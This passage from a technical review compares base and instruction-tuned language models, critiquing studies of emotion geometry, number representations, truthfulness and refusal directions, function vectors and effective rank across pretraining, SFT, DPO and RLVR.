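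The grief results are not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Keeman ran 48 tests, one for each emotion in each model. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction multiplies each p-value by 48 and divides it by its rank, so the second-smallest rises from 0.006 to 0.144, and no result falls below 0.05. He treats the two results with the lowest p-values as a lead to follow up, and estimates that the tests had only a 20–40% chance of detecting most of the gaps he observed.

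Even if an uncorrected p-value falls below 0.05 after tuning, that doesn't show that tuning had an effect. Llama's p-values of 0.188 before tuning and 0.006 after correspond to one-sided z-scores of about 0.9 and 2.5. If the two tests were independent, the difference of 1.6 would have a standard error of 1.4, so chance could easily produce it. The tests aren't independent, because they use the same vignettes, so resampling the vignettes for the base and tuned models together would give a more sensitive test. Keeman recommends using about three times as many vignettes. His company, Keido Labs, has since released a larger set that covers six topic areas instead of three.

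### Organisation and encoding

Keeman concludes that instruction tuning changes "organization, not encoding". A model encodes emotion if a probe can recover a text's emotion from its vector. The vectors are organised by emotion if differences in emotion account for much of the distance between texts. A model can encode emotion perfectly even when other differences account for most of that distance, as in this example with two coordinates.

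| Text | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| grief, with keywords | (1, 5) | (1, 0.5) |
| grief, vignette | (1, −5) | (1, −0.5) |
| rage, with keywords | (−1, 5) | (−1, 0.5) |
| rage, vignette | (−1, −5) | (−1, −0.5) |

The sign of the first coordinate identifies the emotion both before and after tuning, so a probe scores 1.000 in both cases. The emotion silhouette rises from −0.39 to 0.53, and the text-set silhouette falls from 0.80 to −0.19. The silhouettes change because they are computed from distances, which include the second coordinate, while a probe can ignore it. A probe that already scores perfectly in the base model also cannot improve after tuning.

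The probes on vignettes did have a little room to improve, but their scores fell slightly after tuning in all three pairs. Keeman also trained probes on the keyword-rich texts and tested them on the vignettes. If tuning had made the models represent emotion more similarly in the two kinds of text, these probes should have improved. Instead, their scores fell from 0.927 to 0.925 in Llama 3 8B, from 0.943 to 0.921 in Gemma and from 0.852 to 0.809 in the smallest model. These results fit the example, where only the difference in style shrinks, better than they fit Keeman's suggestion that tuning makes emotion more accessible.

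A separate measure exaggerates the change in Llama. Across the two text sets, the average cosine was 0.956 for matching emotions and 0.945 for different ones in the base model, and 0.887 and 0.780 in the tuned model. The gap therefore rose almost tenfold, from 0.011 to 0.107, though another of Keeman's tables gives the base gap as 0.001. But a strong shared direction compresses the differences between cosines, especially in the base model, where the cosines are closer to 1. Dividing each gap by one minus the cosine for different emotions corrects for this if the vectors have the same shared part and their individual parts are equally long. The corrected gap rises from 0.20 to 0.49 in Llama and falls from 0.39 to −0.05 in Gemma, so the two models still change in opposite directions.

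### The layer problem

Keeman measured geometry at each model's "peak probing layer", the layer where its probe scored highest. When probes score close to 1.000, tiny differences in score can determine which layer counts as the peak. For the keyword-rich texts, the peak is layer 18 of 32 in base Llama 3 8B and layer 32 in the tuned version. In Gemma 2 9B, it is layer 33 of 42 in the base model and layer 22 in the tuned version.

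If he used those layers for the geometry, the model measured at the deeper layer had the higher emotion silhouette in both families. Depth alone could then explain both the rise in Llama and the fall in Gemma. At Llama's last layer, the vector at the colon also directly determines the next token, which is the model's answer to the question about emotion, so texts that lead to the same answer should have similar vectors there.

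The two 1-billion-parameter Llama models peaked at layers 12 and 11, and their silhouette scores barely differed. One small pair isn't enough to establish that depth is the cause, but Keeman recorded activations at every layer, so he could compare the base and tuned models at matching depths.

### The same Gemma model with 171 emotions

*The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* found that tuning had very little effect on the same Gemma 2 9B pair. The disagreement between the base and tuned models' similarity tables averaged 0.0055 in the middle third of the layers and 0.0073 in the last third. Those ranges include layers 22 and 33, so tuning probably didn't change the arrangement of emotions much at either layer, at least for Hollowell's stories.

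| | Eight-emotion study | 171-emotion study |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional texts | 176, in two styles | 205,200, in one style |
| Texts per emotion | 22 | 1,200 |
| Prompt | question about emotion, with two examples | story alone |
| Token | colon after "Answer" | average from the 50th token onward |
| Layer in Gemma 2 9B | peak probing layer, apparently 33 (base) and 22 (tuned) | 28 in both |
| Main statistics | silhouettes and cosine gaps between texts | similarities between emotion averages |
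| Number format | float16 | bfloat16 |

The difference in statistics could explain the disagreement even if both results are correct. In the example with grief and rage, the average vectors are (1, 0) and (−1, 0) both before and after tuning, so Hollowell's method would find no change. The silhouettes change because they depend on the differences between individual texts about the same emotion, which averaging removes. Hollowell also used only one style of story, so he couldn't test whether tuning changes how far apart two styles are.

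The prompt and token could also matter. At the colon, the model is preparing an answer, and tuning may change that preparation without changing how the model represents a story as it processes the text. Keeman tested removing the worked examples, but only measured the effect on probe scores in the tuned 1-billion-parameter Llama.

Another possible cause in Gemma is the few high-variance coordinates that lowered the correlation between the two 9-billion-parameter models on neutral dialogues. In Hollowell's study, leaving out the highest-variance coordinate raised that correlation from −0.121 to 0.77, and leaving out two raised it to 0.92. If these coordinates are also large at the colon, they could dominate the distances between Keeman's texts and lower the tuned model's emotion silhouette.

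The small number of texts adds noise, and Keeman gives no margins of error for his silhouettes. The number format is a less likely explanation, because he reports none of the undefined values that Jeong got with float16. The absence of emotion words can't explain the disagreement by itself, since Hollowell's stories also avoided them. Hollowell has released activations for individual stories at layer 28 in both models, so the two models' emotion silhouettes could be compared directly.

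### Synthetic and human-written text in Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2

Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025), in *Emotions Where Art Thou*, also compared emotion across different kinds of text. They found the main directions of emotional variation using neutral sentences that a model had rewritten to express nine categories, including "neutral". They then tested eight human-written datasets in six languages, ranging from Reddit comments to eighteenth- and nineteenth-century German plays. Their models included base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2.

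For each emotion, they measured the cosine between its average vector in the synthetic text and in the human text. On English datasets, tuning raised the average cosine from 0.84 to 0.93 in Llama and from 0.88 to 0.90 in OLMo. On the other languages, it rose from 0.84 to 0.94 in Llama and from 0.83 to 0.89 in OLMo. These averages cover only matching emotions. Without the cosines for mismatched emotions, which Keeman reports in his study, the rise could reflect a stronger direction shared by all emotions.

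The error left after fitting a linear map between the two kinds of text roughly halved in both families. That error isn't adjusted for the size of the activations, so shrinking the activations by about 30% would also roughly halve it without improving the fit.

Reichman and colleagues also calculated stress, which adds up the squared differences between corresponding distances in the two kinds of text and divides by the total squared distance. Higher stress means greater mismatch. On English text, tuning raised stress from 0.15 to 0.22 in Llama and lowered it from 0.59 to 0.32 in OLMo, though they are inconsistent about OLMo and in one place describe the tuned model's stress as higher. Most of Llama's rise comes from one dataset of news headlines, where stress went from 0.14 to 0.36. Across the other three English datasets, the average rose only from 0.15 to about 0.17.

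A second measure, distortion, got worse after tuning in both families. In some sets of results, it was so high that the researchers reported only the share of affected layers. This happened in one of the nine sets for base Llama and four for tuned Llama. In OLMo, it happened in none before tuning and all nine after. Distortion divides one distance by another, so it can become enormous when a few vectors are nearly identical and the distance in the denominator is close to zero. This could explain how OLMo's stress fell while its distortion rose.

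Their probe results show a clearer difference between the families, but only without EmoEvent, a dataset of tweets that looks faulty. Four of the five models in the study scored 0.11 on both its English and Spanish versions, the accuracy expected from guessing among nine categories. Base Llama scored 0.55 in English and 0.50 in Spanish. Without EmoEvent, average accuracy on human-written text rises from 0.40 to 0.52 in Llama after tuning, but only from 0.54 to 0.56 in OLMo.

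The order of emotions along the main directions was less stable than one might expect from these averages. Along the first component, the tuned Llama's order had an average rank correlation of 0.73 with its own base model's, about the same as the 0.75 between base OLMo and base Llama. In Jeong's study, the same Llama pair had a correlation of 0.950, but he compared distances between 21 emotions at the best layer. With only nine categories, moving one from first place to sixth lowers a perfect rank correlation to 0.75.

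## Numbers, truth and refusal before and after instruction tuning

Base models and their instruction-tuned versions have nearly the same geometry for numbers and factual statements, much as the two versions of Gemma 2 did for emotions. Unlike emotions, numbers and factual statements have right answers, so researchers can more easily test whether a model is able to use the structure they find in it. The tuned models do far better on some tests, so tuning must add something that these comparisons of geometry miss.

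According to the superficial alignment hypothesis, which Jeong linked to his own results, a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and instruction tuning mainly teaches it which style and format to use with people. Researchers at Meta and several universities proposed this in 2023, after they fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter Llama model on just 1,000 example answers, without preference optimisation or reinforcement learning, and got a capable assistant. If the hypothesis is right, a base model should be able to do most of what its tuned version can when the prompt makes clear what kind of answer is expected.

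### Number geometry in Llama 3 8B

*Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (Cacioli, 2026) measured how language models space out numbers. Cacioli put 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000 into five short sentences, averaged each number's vectors, and compared the distances between the averages with several ideal patterns. In a linear pattern, the distance is the difference between the two numbers, so 10 and 20 are ten times as far apart as 1 and 2. In a logarithmic pattern, both pairs are equally far apart, because $\log 20 - \log 10 = \log 2 - \log 1$.

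The logarithmic pattern fitted better than the linear one in every model. At the best layers of the tuned Llama 3 8B, the distances had a rank correlation of 0.93 to 0.96 with the logarithmic pattern and 0.51 to 0.69 with the linear one, though Cacioli acknowledges that rank correlation can't distinguish a logarithm from other smooth compressions. The compression may come from the training text. In 500,000 web documents, Cacioli found that a number ten times as large as another appears about a sixth as often. Pretraining exposes a model to this difference in frequency, and the base version of Llama 3 8B already had a correlation of 0.95 with the logarithmic pattern.

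A companion study, Cacioli's *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026), looked for a jump in the spacing where numbers gain a digit. For the numbers 4 to 20, he compared the logarithmic pattern with one that adds a fixed extra distance to every pair on opposite sides of 10, then repeated the comparison for numbers on either side of 100. The extra distance improved the fit in both versions of Llama, and tuning had no consistent effect on the size of the improvement. The number of tokens can't explain the jump at 10, because 9 and 10 are each a single token in Llama's vocabulary.

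| Measure in Llama 3 8B | Base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with logarithmic pattern | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Improvement from extra distance at 10 | 0.032 | 0.023 |
| Improvement from extra distance at 100 | 0.305 | 0.319 |
| Gap between 9 and 10, relative to average gap | 1.71 | 1.57 |
| Accuracy comparing quantities in mixed formats | 50% | 78.5% |
| Accuracy comparing numerals | chance | at least 99.9% |

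The model may not use this geometry to compare numbers. Cacioli shifted the tuned model's vectors along the direction in which magnitude increases and measured how much its answers changed. The shift had 4.1 times the effect of a shift in a random direction at layer 5, but only 1.2 times the effect at layer 23, where the logarithmic pattern was strongest. Tuning could therefore have changed how the early layers contribute to an answer without altering the correlations in the table.

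### Why the base model scored 50%

In the mixed-format test, the model has to pick the larger of two quantities, such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight". The base model scored at chance even though its number geometry was orderly, so Cacioli concluded that the geometry comes from pretraining and the ability to use it comes from instruction tuning.

But his own results show that a capable model can easily score 50%. The tuned models also scored 50% with his preregistered prompt, until he labelled the options A and B and added the chat template. Even then, the tuned Mistral 7B scored 50% when comparing plain numerals such as 47 and 83. He ruled out formatting as the cause and attributed the score to a failure of the model's instruction tuning. Yet the same model scored 99.4% on numeral comparisons in another part of the study, and at least 99.9% in the companion study.

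A preference for one position can hide an ability completely. Suppose that a model's score for option A exceeds its score for option B by $b + e$ when A is the larger number and by $b - e$ when B is. Here $e$ is the effect of the numbers and $b$ is a constant preference for A. If $b = 2$ and $e = 1$, the differences are 3 and 1, so the model always picks A and is right half the time. Presenting each pair in both orders and taking half the difference between the results gives

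$$\frac{(b+e)-(b-e)}{2} = e$$

which is positive, so the corrected answer is right every time.

Base Llama 3 8B stayed at chance in the companion study even after a correction for order, so position bias can't be the whole explanation. The gap between the two options' scores averaged only 0.06 to 0.08, or odds of about 52 to 48, compared with thousands to one in the tuned model. The base model received the question without a chat template, and a bare "A" or "B" may have been an unlikely continuation. The numbers still influenced its output slightly, since the gap was larger when the two numbers lay on opposite sides of 10.

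A base model usually needs a few worked examples to show what kind of answer should follow. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3.1 8B, a close relative of Llama 3 8B, four labeled statements, such as "Seventy-eight is larger than seventy-three. This statement is: TRUE". The model then had to label a new statement.

They then compared pairs of statements that differed only in the first number, one true and one false. They replaced the vectors for the false statement, one at a time, with their counterparts from the true one, and measured how far each replacement moved the answer towards "TRUE". The resulting maps of influential layers and tokens correlated at 0.997 between the base and tuned models. This suggests that the base model's answer depends on the numbers in much the same way as the tuned model's. They also report that the base version of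 Mistral 7B performed well on these statements.

The base model's 50% is therefore weak evidence that it can't compare numbers. A better test would give base Llama 3 8B several solved comparisons, such as "three dozen" with "twenty-eight", and average its score over both orders of each pair. A score near 78.5% would support the superficial alignment hypothesis, while a score at chance would suggest that tuning added the ability to compare numbers.

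Tuning doesn't guarantee that a model can use its geometry either. The tuned Llama and Mistral models also had logarithmic geometry for durations and distances, but scored only 47% to 50% when comparing pairs of them. Many pairs mixed units, as in "1 year" and "200 days", so the models may have failed to convert the units rather than to compare the quantities.

### Grammar across languages

In *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026) studied verb conjugation, which base models can do without following a request. Each prompt gives a verb and a pronoun, and the model has to continue with the right form, such as "speaks" after "he". They analyzed attention heads, the parallel units that make up the attention part of each block.

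They replaced each head's output on one prompt with its output on a prompt with a different pronoun, and measured how far this moved the prediction towards the verb form for the new pronoun. The results for all heads give a map of which heads matter in a language. Within each model, they correlated the maps of different languages. The average correlation was 0.59 among languages whose verbs change with the subject, so the models use some of the same heads for Spanish, Finnish and Hindi.

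Gidi and colleagues compared base and tuned versions of BLOOM 1.7B, Gemma 2 2B, Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2 1.5B on a smaller set of languages. The similarity between languages changed only modestly after tuning, and in no consistent direction, whereas during the pretraining of BLOOM 1.7B it tended to rise between steps 1,000 and 300,000. They concluded that the shared structure is already present in base models and that tuning doesn't substantially reorganise it.

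However, their method can miss some kinds of reorganisation. They correlated the maps of different languages within one model, but never a base model's map with its tuned version's. If tuning made the model use a different head for both Spanish and Italian, the two maps would change together and their similarity would stay the same. Correlating the Spanish maps from before and after tuning would show whether the model still uses the same heads. They also kept only prompts that the model completed correctly, so the results wouldn't show an improvement in grammatical accuracy.

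### Truth and factual knowledge

Du and colleagues made a more direct comparison of base and tuned models by finding a "truthfulness direction" in each. The method subtracts the average vector for false statements from the average for true ones:

$$t = \bar h_{\text{true}} - \bar h_{\text{false}}$$

In Llama 3.1 8B, all the vectors came from the last token at layer 12. The paper describes the cosine similarities between the directions from the base, SFT and final models as high.

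They then tested whether the base model's direction could replace the final model's own. For each of six sets of statements, they built a probe from the other five sets and used it to sort true statements from false ones. On the final model's vectors, the final model's own probes averaged 92.7% accuracy and the base model's probes averaged 93.2%. They also added or subtracted each direction to switch the final model's answer between "TRUE" and "FALSE". On a scale where 1 means a complete switch, the average effect was 0.76 with the final model's direction and 0.78 with the base model's.

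The steering result is the stronger evidence. If true statements cluster tightly around (1, 0) and false ones around (−1, 0), a probe pointing towards (1, 1) separates them perfectly even though it is 45 degrees off. But adding a vector in that direction moves a false statement less far towards the true cluster than adding one of the same length along (1, 0). Equal effects from the two models' directions therefore suggest the directions are close.

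Du and colleagues give inconsistent accounts of whether the prompts used to find the truth direction included the four worked examples. If the prompts did, the direction may partly reflect the model being about to output "TRUE" rather than how it represents truth. Du and colleagues also left an SFT version of Mistral 7B out of the comparison because it performed at chance on these datasets, which may have removed a case in which tuning disrupted the geometry.

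Factual knowledge seems to stay in roughly the same place. The researchers repeated their replacement experiment with statements about cities, Spanish vocabulary and facts from the tuning data. For these and the number statements, the maps of influential layers and tokens correlated at 0.98 or more between the base and final versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Individual positions matched less closely, with the largest differences ranging from 0.2 to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

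A vector from the base model almost always had the right effect when moved into the tuned model, but a vector from the tuned model often failed in the base model. Du and colleagues infer that tuning preserves the original representations of knowledge and also develops new ones. This fits poorly with the idea that tuning changes only style, although some of the new representations could concern how to format the answer.

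### Refusal

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, so tuning is more likely to change the geometry of refusal. Du and colleagues calculated a refusal direction by subtracting the average vector for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones. In Llama 3.1 8B, they report a very low cosine similarity between the base model's direction and those of the SFT and final models, and conclude that post-training changes the refusal direction.

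Unlike the truthfulness directions, these directions come from a different token in each model. The researchers chose the position that worked best in each one, which was the fourth token from the end in the base model, the second from the end in the SFT model and the last in the final model. They also prompted the base model in a plain format with the labels "User" and "Assistant", but used the official chat templates for the tuned models. Directions from different tokens can differ even within one model, so tuning may account for only part of the low cosine similarity.

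Their results for two other model families are consistent with an effect of prompt format. In Qwen 1.5 0.5B, the base and tuned models' directions both came from the last token at the same layer, and the prompt formats were nearly identical. The base model's direction was a much closer substitute for the tuned model's than it was in Llama. In Gemma 2 9B, the layer and token position also matched, but the prompt formats ended differently, and the base model's direction was a poor substitute. The Qwen model is by far the smallest of the three, so size could also explain the difference.

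The subtraction may also capture different things before and after tuning. A base model seldom refuses, so the difference between its averages may mostly reflect what the requests are about. In a tuned model, the difference also reflects whether the model is about to refuse. The low cosine could then mean that tuning added a second direction and left the first in place. Calculating both directions from the same token of the same text would remove the differences in format. Comparing directions from several tokens within one model would show how low the cosine can be without any tuning.

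### Task vectors from instructions

Instruction tuning is meant above all to make models follow instructions. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, examined this ability with function vectors, which represent a task such as naming a country's capital. They built a vector for each of about 50 simple tasks:

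1. Run prompts that state the task in words, and average the output of each attention head at the last token.
2. Insert each head's average into a prompt that says nothing about the task, and measure how much more probable the right answer becomes.
3. Select the 20 heads with the largest effects across tasks, and add up their averages for the task in question.

For task $t$, with $A$ as the set of selected heads and $\bar a_j^{\,t}$ as the average output of head $j$, the function vector is

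$$v_t = \sum_{j \in A} \bar a_j^{\,t}$$

The researchers added this vector to the residual stream a third of the way through the model's layers, using prompts that contained no instructions or examples. Accuracy rose from below 20% to above 50% in the best models. Vectors built from instructions worked substantially better in tuned models than in base models.

Vectors from tuned models also worked in three of the five base models, Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B, where they raised accuracy almost to the level that the tuned versions reached with the same vectors. In the two Llama 3.2 models, they had almost no effect or slightly reduced accuracy. Vectors can transfer because tuning starts from the base model's weights, so the two models' coordinates still largely correspond, unlike those of separately trained models. The three base models where the vectors worked can evidently carry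 out many of the tasks once they have the right vector, but they are worse at producing that vector from a written instruction.

In the OLMo 2 7B checkpoints, vectors built from worked examples were effective at every stage, including in the base model. Vectors built from instructions became more effective after SFT and again after DPO, but their effectiveness changed little in the reinforcement-learning stage that followed.

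Davidson and colleagues suggest that post-training creates an alternative way for a model to work out what the task is. Tuning doesn't seem to connect instructions to the heads that already handle examples. The 20 heads identified for instructions and the 20 for examples had only four in common in Llama 3.1 8B and seven in Llama 3.2 3B, both before and after tuning. The heads used only for instructions did change, and were in earlier layers in the tuned models.

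This contradicts the superficial alignment hypothesis only if working out a task from an instruction alone counts as an ability. Tuning supplies part of this skill, which goes beyond style and format, but the base models can already carry out the task after seeing examples. The hypothesis was also based on much lighter tuning, with 1,000 example answers. Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2 went through several stages of post-training, which could add abilities that the lighter tuning would not.

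## Expansion and compression from pretraining to reinforcement learning

Li and colleagues studied both pretraining and post-training, whereas comparing a base model with its tuned version covers only the latter. They used checkpoints of OLMo 2 and Pythia for pretraining and of Tülu 3.1 for post-training, and measured how many directions a model's representations occupy, regardless of what the texts are about. That number fell at the start of pretraining, rose two- to threefold, then fell again. In post-training, SFT and DPO raised it and RLVR lowered it. The models improved at some tasks while the number was rising and at others while it was falling, so neither a rise nor a fall is a reliable sign of maturity.

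### Effective rank and eigenvalue decay

For each pretraining checkpoint, Li and colleagues took 15,000 web texts of up to 512 tokens and kept the last token's vector at the last layer. The variance of the centred vectors divides among perpendicular directions, the principal components. The variance along direction $i$ is its eigenvalue $\sigma_i$, and its share of the total is $p_i$. The effective rank, which they call RankMe, is

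$$\text{RankMe} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big)$$

With four equal shares, the sum in brackets comes to $\ln 4$ and the effective rank is 4. With shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, it is

$$\exp\big(-0.7 \ln 0.7 - 3 \times 0.1 \ln 0.1\big) \approx e^{0.94} \approx 2.6$$

The participation ratio, which Hollowell used for emotion vectors, gives 1.9 for the same shares. It squares each share, so directions with small shares count for less. Effective dimensions from different studies are therefore comparable only if the studies use the same formula.

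The second measure is the decay rate $\alpha$. Li and colleagues sort the eigenvalues from largest to smallest and fit the curve $\sigma_i \propto i^{-\alpha}$. If $\alpha$ is 1, the tenth eigenvalue is a tenth of the first, and if $\alpha$ is 2, it is a hundredth. When the decay rate is higher, fewer directions hold most of the variance, so the effective rank is usually lower.

### Three phases of pretraining

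Effective rank collapses in the first phase, while the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, is still rising. At step 1,000, OLMo 2 7B writes repetitive text that has little to do with the prompt. *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold* (2026) reports a similar collapse in a model trained from random weights on time series. A model that started from language-pretrained weights did not show this collapse, so it may depend more on random starting weights than on language.

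In the second phase, effective rank grows, and the model learns which short sequences of words are common. To measure this learning, Li and colleagues compared Pythia with a much simpler predictor. For each token, the predictor finds the longest run of preceding tokens that also occurs in the training data, and bases its prediction on what followed that run there. On questions from the trivia test TriviaQA, the run was at most five tokens long in 89% of cases. The rank correlation between Pythia's probabilities and the predictor's rose during this phase and peaked near its end.

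In the third phase, effective rank falls as variance concentrates in the leading directions. The correlation with the simple predictor levels off or declines slightly, while accuracy on TriviaQA rises sharply. Li and colleagues attribute the rise to better use of long contexts. But TriviaQA tests factual knowledge, so the models may instead have memorised more facts, and a comparison based on short phrases could miss this. Accuracy on SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions, improves throughout the second and third phases.

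The training loss fell almost steadily and did not reflect these phases. Li and colleagues found the same sequence in intermediate layers, on other datasets and in Pythia models from 160 million to 12 billion parameters. There may be more than three phases, because OLMo 2 7B showed hints of further expansion and compression late in its training run.

Other measures partly agree. *The Shape of Learning* (Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues, 2023) estimated local dimension by comparing each point's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. Averaged over layers, this dimension rose and then fell during the pretraining of Bloom, Pythia and TinyLlama models. The timing did not match the period of rising learning rates. In Bloom 3B and Pythia 2.8B, the share of variance in the single largest direction instead grew and then levelled off.

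In *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models*, Song, Li and colleagues (2026) examined how much tokens vary within one document. In Pythia 1.4B, the participation ratio of this variation also fell early in training and then recovered. In *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) provide evidence of late compression in a smaller model, Pythia 410M. They summarised feed-forward activations as a set of concept directions and calculated an entropy-based effective rank, which fell from 261 to 204 in an intermediate layer between the first and last groups of checkpoints. In the last layer, it started at only 4.4 and fell to 2.2, so how much further the activations can be compressed depends heavily on the layer.

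### A toy model with too few dimensions

To find out what might cause the phases, Li and colleagues built a much simpler model. It multiplies an input $x$ by one matrix to get $d$ features, and multiplies those by a second matrix to get a score for each possible token:

$$f = \theta x, \qquad z = W f$$

A softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and training minimises the same cross-entropy loss as in a language model. Two features of real pretraining turned out to be essential: some tokens are much more frequent than others, and there are fewer dimensions than tokens. Pythia 2.8B, for example, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens but vectors of only 2,560 numbers.

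The model first learns to separate the most frequent tokens. Then, as its predictions for those tokens become more confident, its features spread out and raise the effective rank. Finally, it begins to separate rare tokens. By then it has no unused dimensions, so it reuses existing ones, mainly the dominant direction, and the effective rank falls.

Part of the explanation comes from the mathematics of gradient descent. Let $s_i$ be the singular value of the features along direction $i$, whose square is proportional to the variance there. If the features and the second matrix start with matching singular values, then

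$$\frac{ds_i}{dt} = \eta\, g_i\, s_i$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $g_i$ depends on how much of the remaining prediction error lies along that direction. Li and colleagues emphasise that large directions grow faster because growth is proportional to size. That can't produce compression by itself. If every singular value grows by 10%, all the variance shares stay the same, and so does the effective rank. The dominant direction must also have a larger $g_i$, as it seems to have in the simulation after about 200 steps.

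Li and colleagues then removed the conditions one at a time. When all tokens were equally frequent, effective rank kept growing and compression never began. The same happened with three dimensions for four tokens, where three are enough because softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between scores. With squared error instead of cross-entropy, effective rank rose quickly and levelled off, without compression.

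These controls show what compression requires in the toy model, but unlike in a language model, the features are linear and learning from one input doesn't affect any other. A more direct test would be to train a transformer on single bytes, so that its vectors had a thousand or more dimensions for only 256 possible values. If it still compressed late in pretraining, the toy model would be missing an important cause.

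### SFT and DPO expand, RLVR compresses

In the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3.1, effective rank rose steadily during SFT, rose further during DPO and fell steadily during RLVR. Li and colleagues explain the effect of DPO by analogy with contrastive training of vision models, which teaches a model to tell matching examples from non-matching ones and also raises effective rank. The term inside DPO's logarithm can be written as

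$$\sigma(\hat r_w - \hat r_l) = \frac{e^{\hat r_w}}{e^{\hat r_w} + e^{\hat r_l}}$$

where $\hat r_w$ and $\hat r_l$ are the scores of the preferred and rejected answers. This is the probability of picking the preferred answer from the two, so DPO is a contrastive method with one negative example. The analogy makes the rise plausible, but they did not test it by, say, varying the number of rejected answers.

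The weights don't gain or lose rank in the same way. *GRRR* (2026) compares weight matrices across 29 transitions between training stages and finds that SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning leave their singular values almost unchanged. The effective rank of the representations can still change if a matrix keeps its singular values but stretches different directions. For example, if the incoming vectors have variances of 4 and 1 along two directions, a matrix with singular values of 2 and 1 can double one direction and leave the other unchanged. Doubling the first produces variances of 16 and 1, for an effective rank of about 1.25. Doubling the second produces variances of 4 and 4, for an effective rank of 2.

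Li and colleagues linked the fall during RLVR to a loss of variety in the model's attempts at maths problems. They measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. After 2,400 steps of RLVR, the model scored higher than the DPO model it started from at pass@16 on AMC-23, a set of competition problems, but lower at pass@256.

Such a reversal can happen when training makes a model more consistent. A model that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest scores 50% at any $k$. One with a 2% chance of solving each problem on any attempt scores $1 - 0.98^{16}$, or 28%, at pass@16 and 99% at pass@256. The first model is more useful to someone who wants a single answer, though the second can solve more of the problems.

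However, higher effective rank doesn't generally mean more varied output, because a model can represent prompts in more varied ways while responding to each one more predictably. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) measures the branching factor, roughly the number of plausible continuations at each step, as OLMo 2 models write stories. In the 7-billion-parameter model, SFT cut the branching factor by 42.3% and DPO cut it by 20.5%. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the cuts were 14.9% and 25.6%. The same two stages raised effective rank in Tülu. The models and tasks differ, but these results are hard to reconcile with Li and colleagues' suggestion that the expansion encourages exploration.

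They also tested how pretraining length affects SFT. They took checkpoints of OLMo 2 1B and tuned one copy of each on Anthropic's dialogue data and another on AlpacaFarm, a smaller set of instructions. With longer pretraining, the Anthropic-tuned copy's loss fell on unseen examples from Anthropic's data, but levelled off or rose slightly on AlpacaFarm. Its win rate against the AlpacaFarm-tuned copy, as scored by a judge model, also fell from 14% to 9% with longer pretraining.

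Li and colleagues conclude that longer pretraining makes a model more sensitive to the choice of tuning data. The fall probably happened because the AlpacaFarm copies improved more, not because the Anthropic-tuned models became worse. Anthropic-tuned models from late checkpoints won nearly half their comparisons with the one tuned from the final checkpoint.

The role of effective rank in this experiment is unclear. Li and colleagues report that effective rank rose with longer pretraining, but their correlations with SciQ accuracy suggest that it mostly fell as the same 1-billion-parameter model improved. The two analyses may cover different stretches of training.

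### Effective rank and ability

Across checkpoints, SciQ accuracy correlates negatively with effective rank, from −0.62 in OLMo 2 1B to −0.89 in Pythia 6.9B. The p-values are tiny, but they overstate the evidence because successive checkpoints of one run are not independent. Any quantity that drifts in one direction during training will correlate with accuracy. The sign also depends on which checkpoints are available, since SciQ accuracy rose during the expansion too and the correlation would be positive if most checkpoints came from that phase. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their findings are mainly correlational and do not show that changes in geometry cause changes in ability.

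They did intervene on the representations in one experiment, by deleting some of the directions before the model answered SciQ questions.

| Model | All directions | Top 10 removed | Only top 10 kept | Only top 50 kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 0.838 | 0.849 | 0.225 | 0.318 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.896 | 0.893 | 0.202 | 0.327 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.953 | 0.943 | 0.199 | 0.326 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.970 | 0.966 | 0.155 | 0.308 |

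Keeping only the ten directions with the most variance cut the accuracy of OLMo 2 7B from 0.970 to 0.155, below the 0.25 expected from guessing among four options. Removing those ten directions barely changed accuracy. The information needed for the answers must therefore be available in the remaining directions, so the share of variance in the top ten is a poor guide to what the model can do.

The comparison is uneven because keeping only ten directions discards far more directions than removing ten does. Keeping ten random directions instead, as a control, would show whether the dominant ones are unusually uninformative. The experiment also doesn't test whether effective rank itself affects ability, because it doesn't compare models that differ only in how evenly the variance is spread.

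Effective rank can also collapse without much effect on a model's predictions. *A Learning-Rate-Gated Failure of GRPO in a Small Language and Vision-Language Model* (2026) describes web agents trained by reinforcement learning at several learning rates. Some rates lowered the effective rank of a 4-billion-parameter model's late layers and damaged its performance. At the same rates, the effective rank of an 8-billion-parameter model's late layers fell to about two, but its most probable token stayed the same in 78% to 95% of cases.

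### Two meanings of anisotropy

The number of directions a model uses falls in late pretraining, rises during SFT and DPO, and falls again during RLVR, so neither more directions nor fewer consistently indicates a more mature model. Results from Song and colleagues suggest that trained models settle at intermediate values. In the later layers of eight trained models from five families, tokens within a document varied along roughly 117 effective directions, out of 1,536 to 5,120 dimensions. Networks with random weights mostly drifted towards far fewer directions or far more, depending on the scale of those weights. The intermediate value varies, and was 27 for the fully trained Pythia 1.4B, measured on shorter texts.

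The word "anisotropic" makes it tempting to read Li and colleagues' third phase as evidence against Jeong. They describe late pretraining as anisotropic consolidation, while Jeong treats high anisotropy as a sign of immaturity. But he measures the average cosine of raw activations, while they centre the vectors first. Let $\mu$ be the mean vector and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix, whose trace $\operatorname{tr}\Sigma$ is the total variance. For many vectors of similar length,

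$$\text{average cosine} \approx \frac{\lVert\mu\rVert^2}{\lVert\mu\rVert^2 + \operatorname{tr}\Sigma}$$

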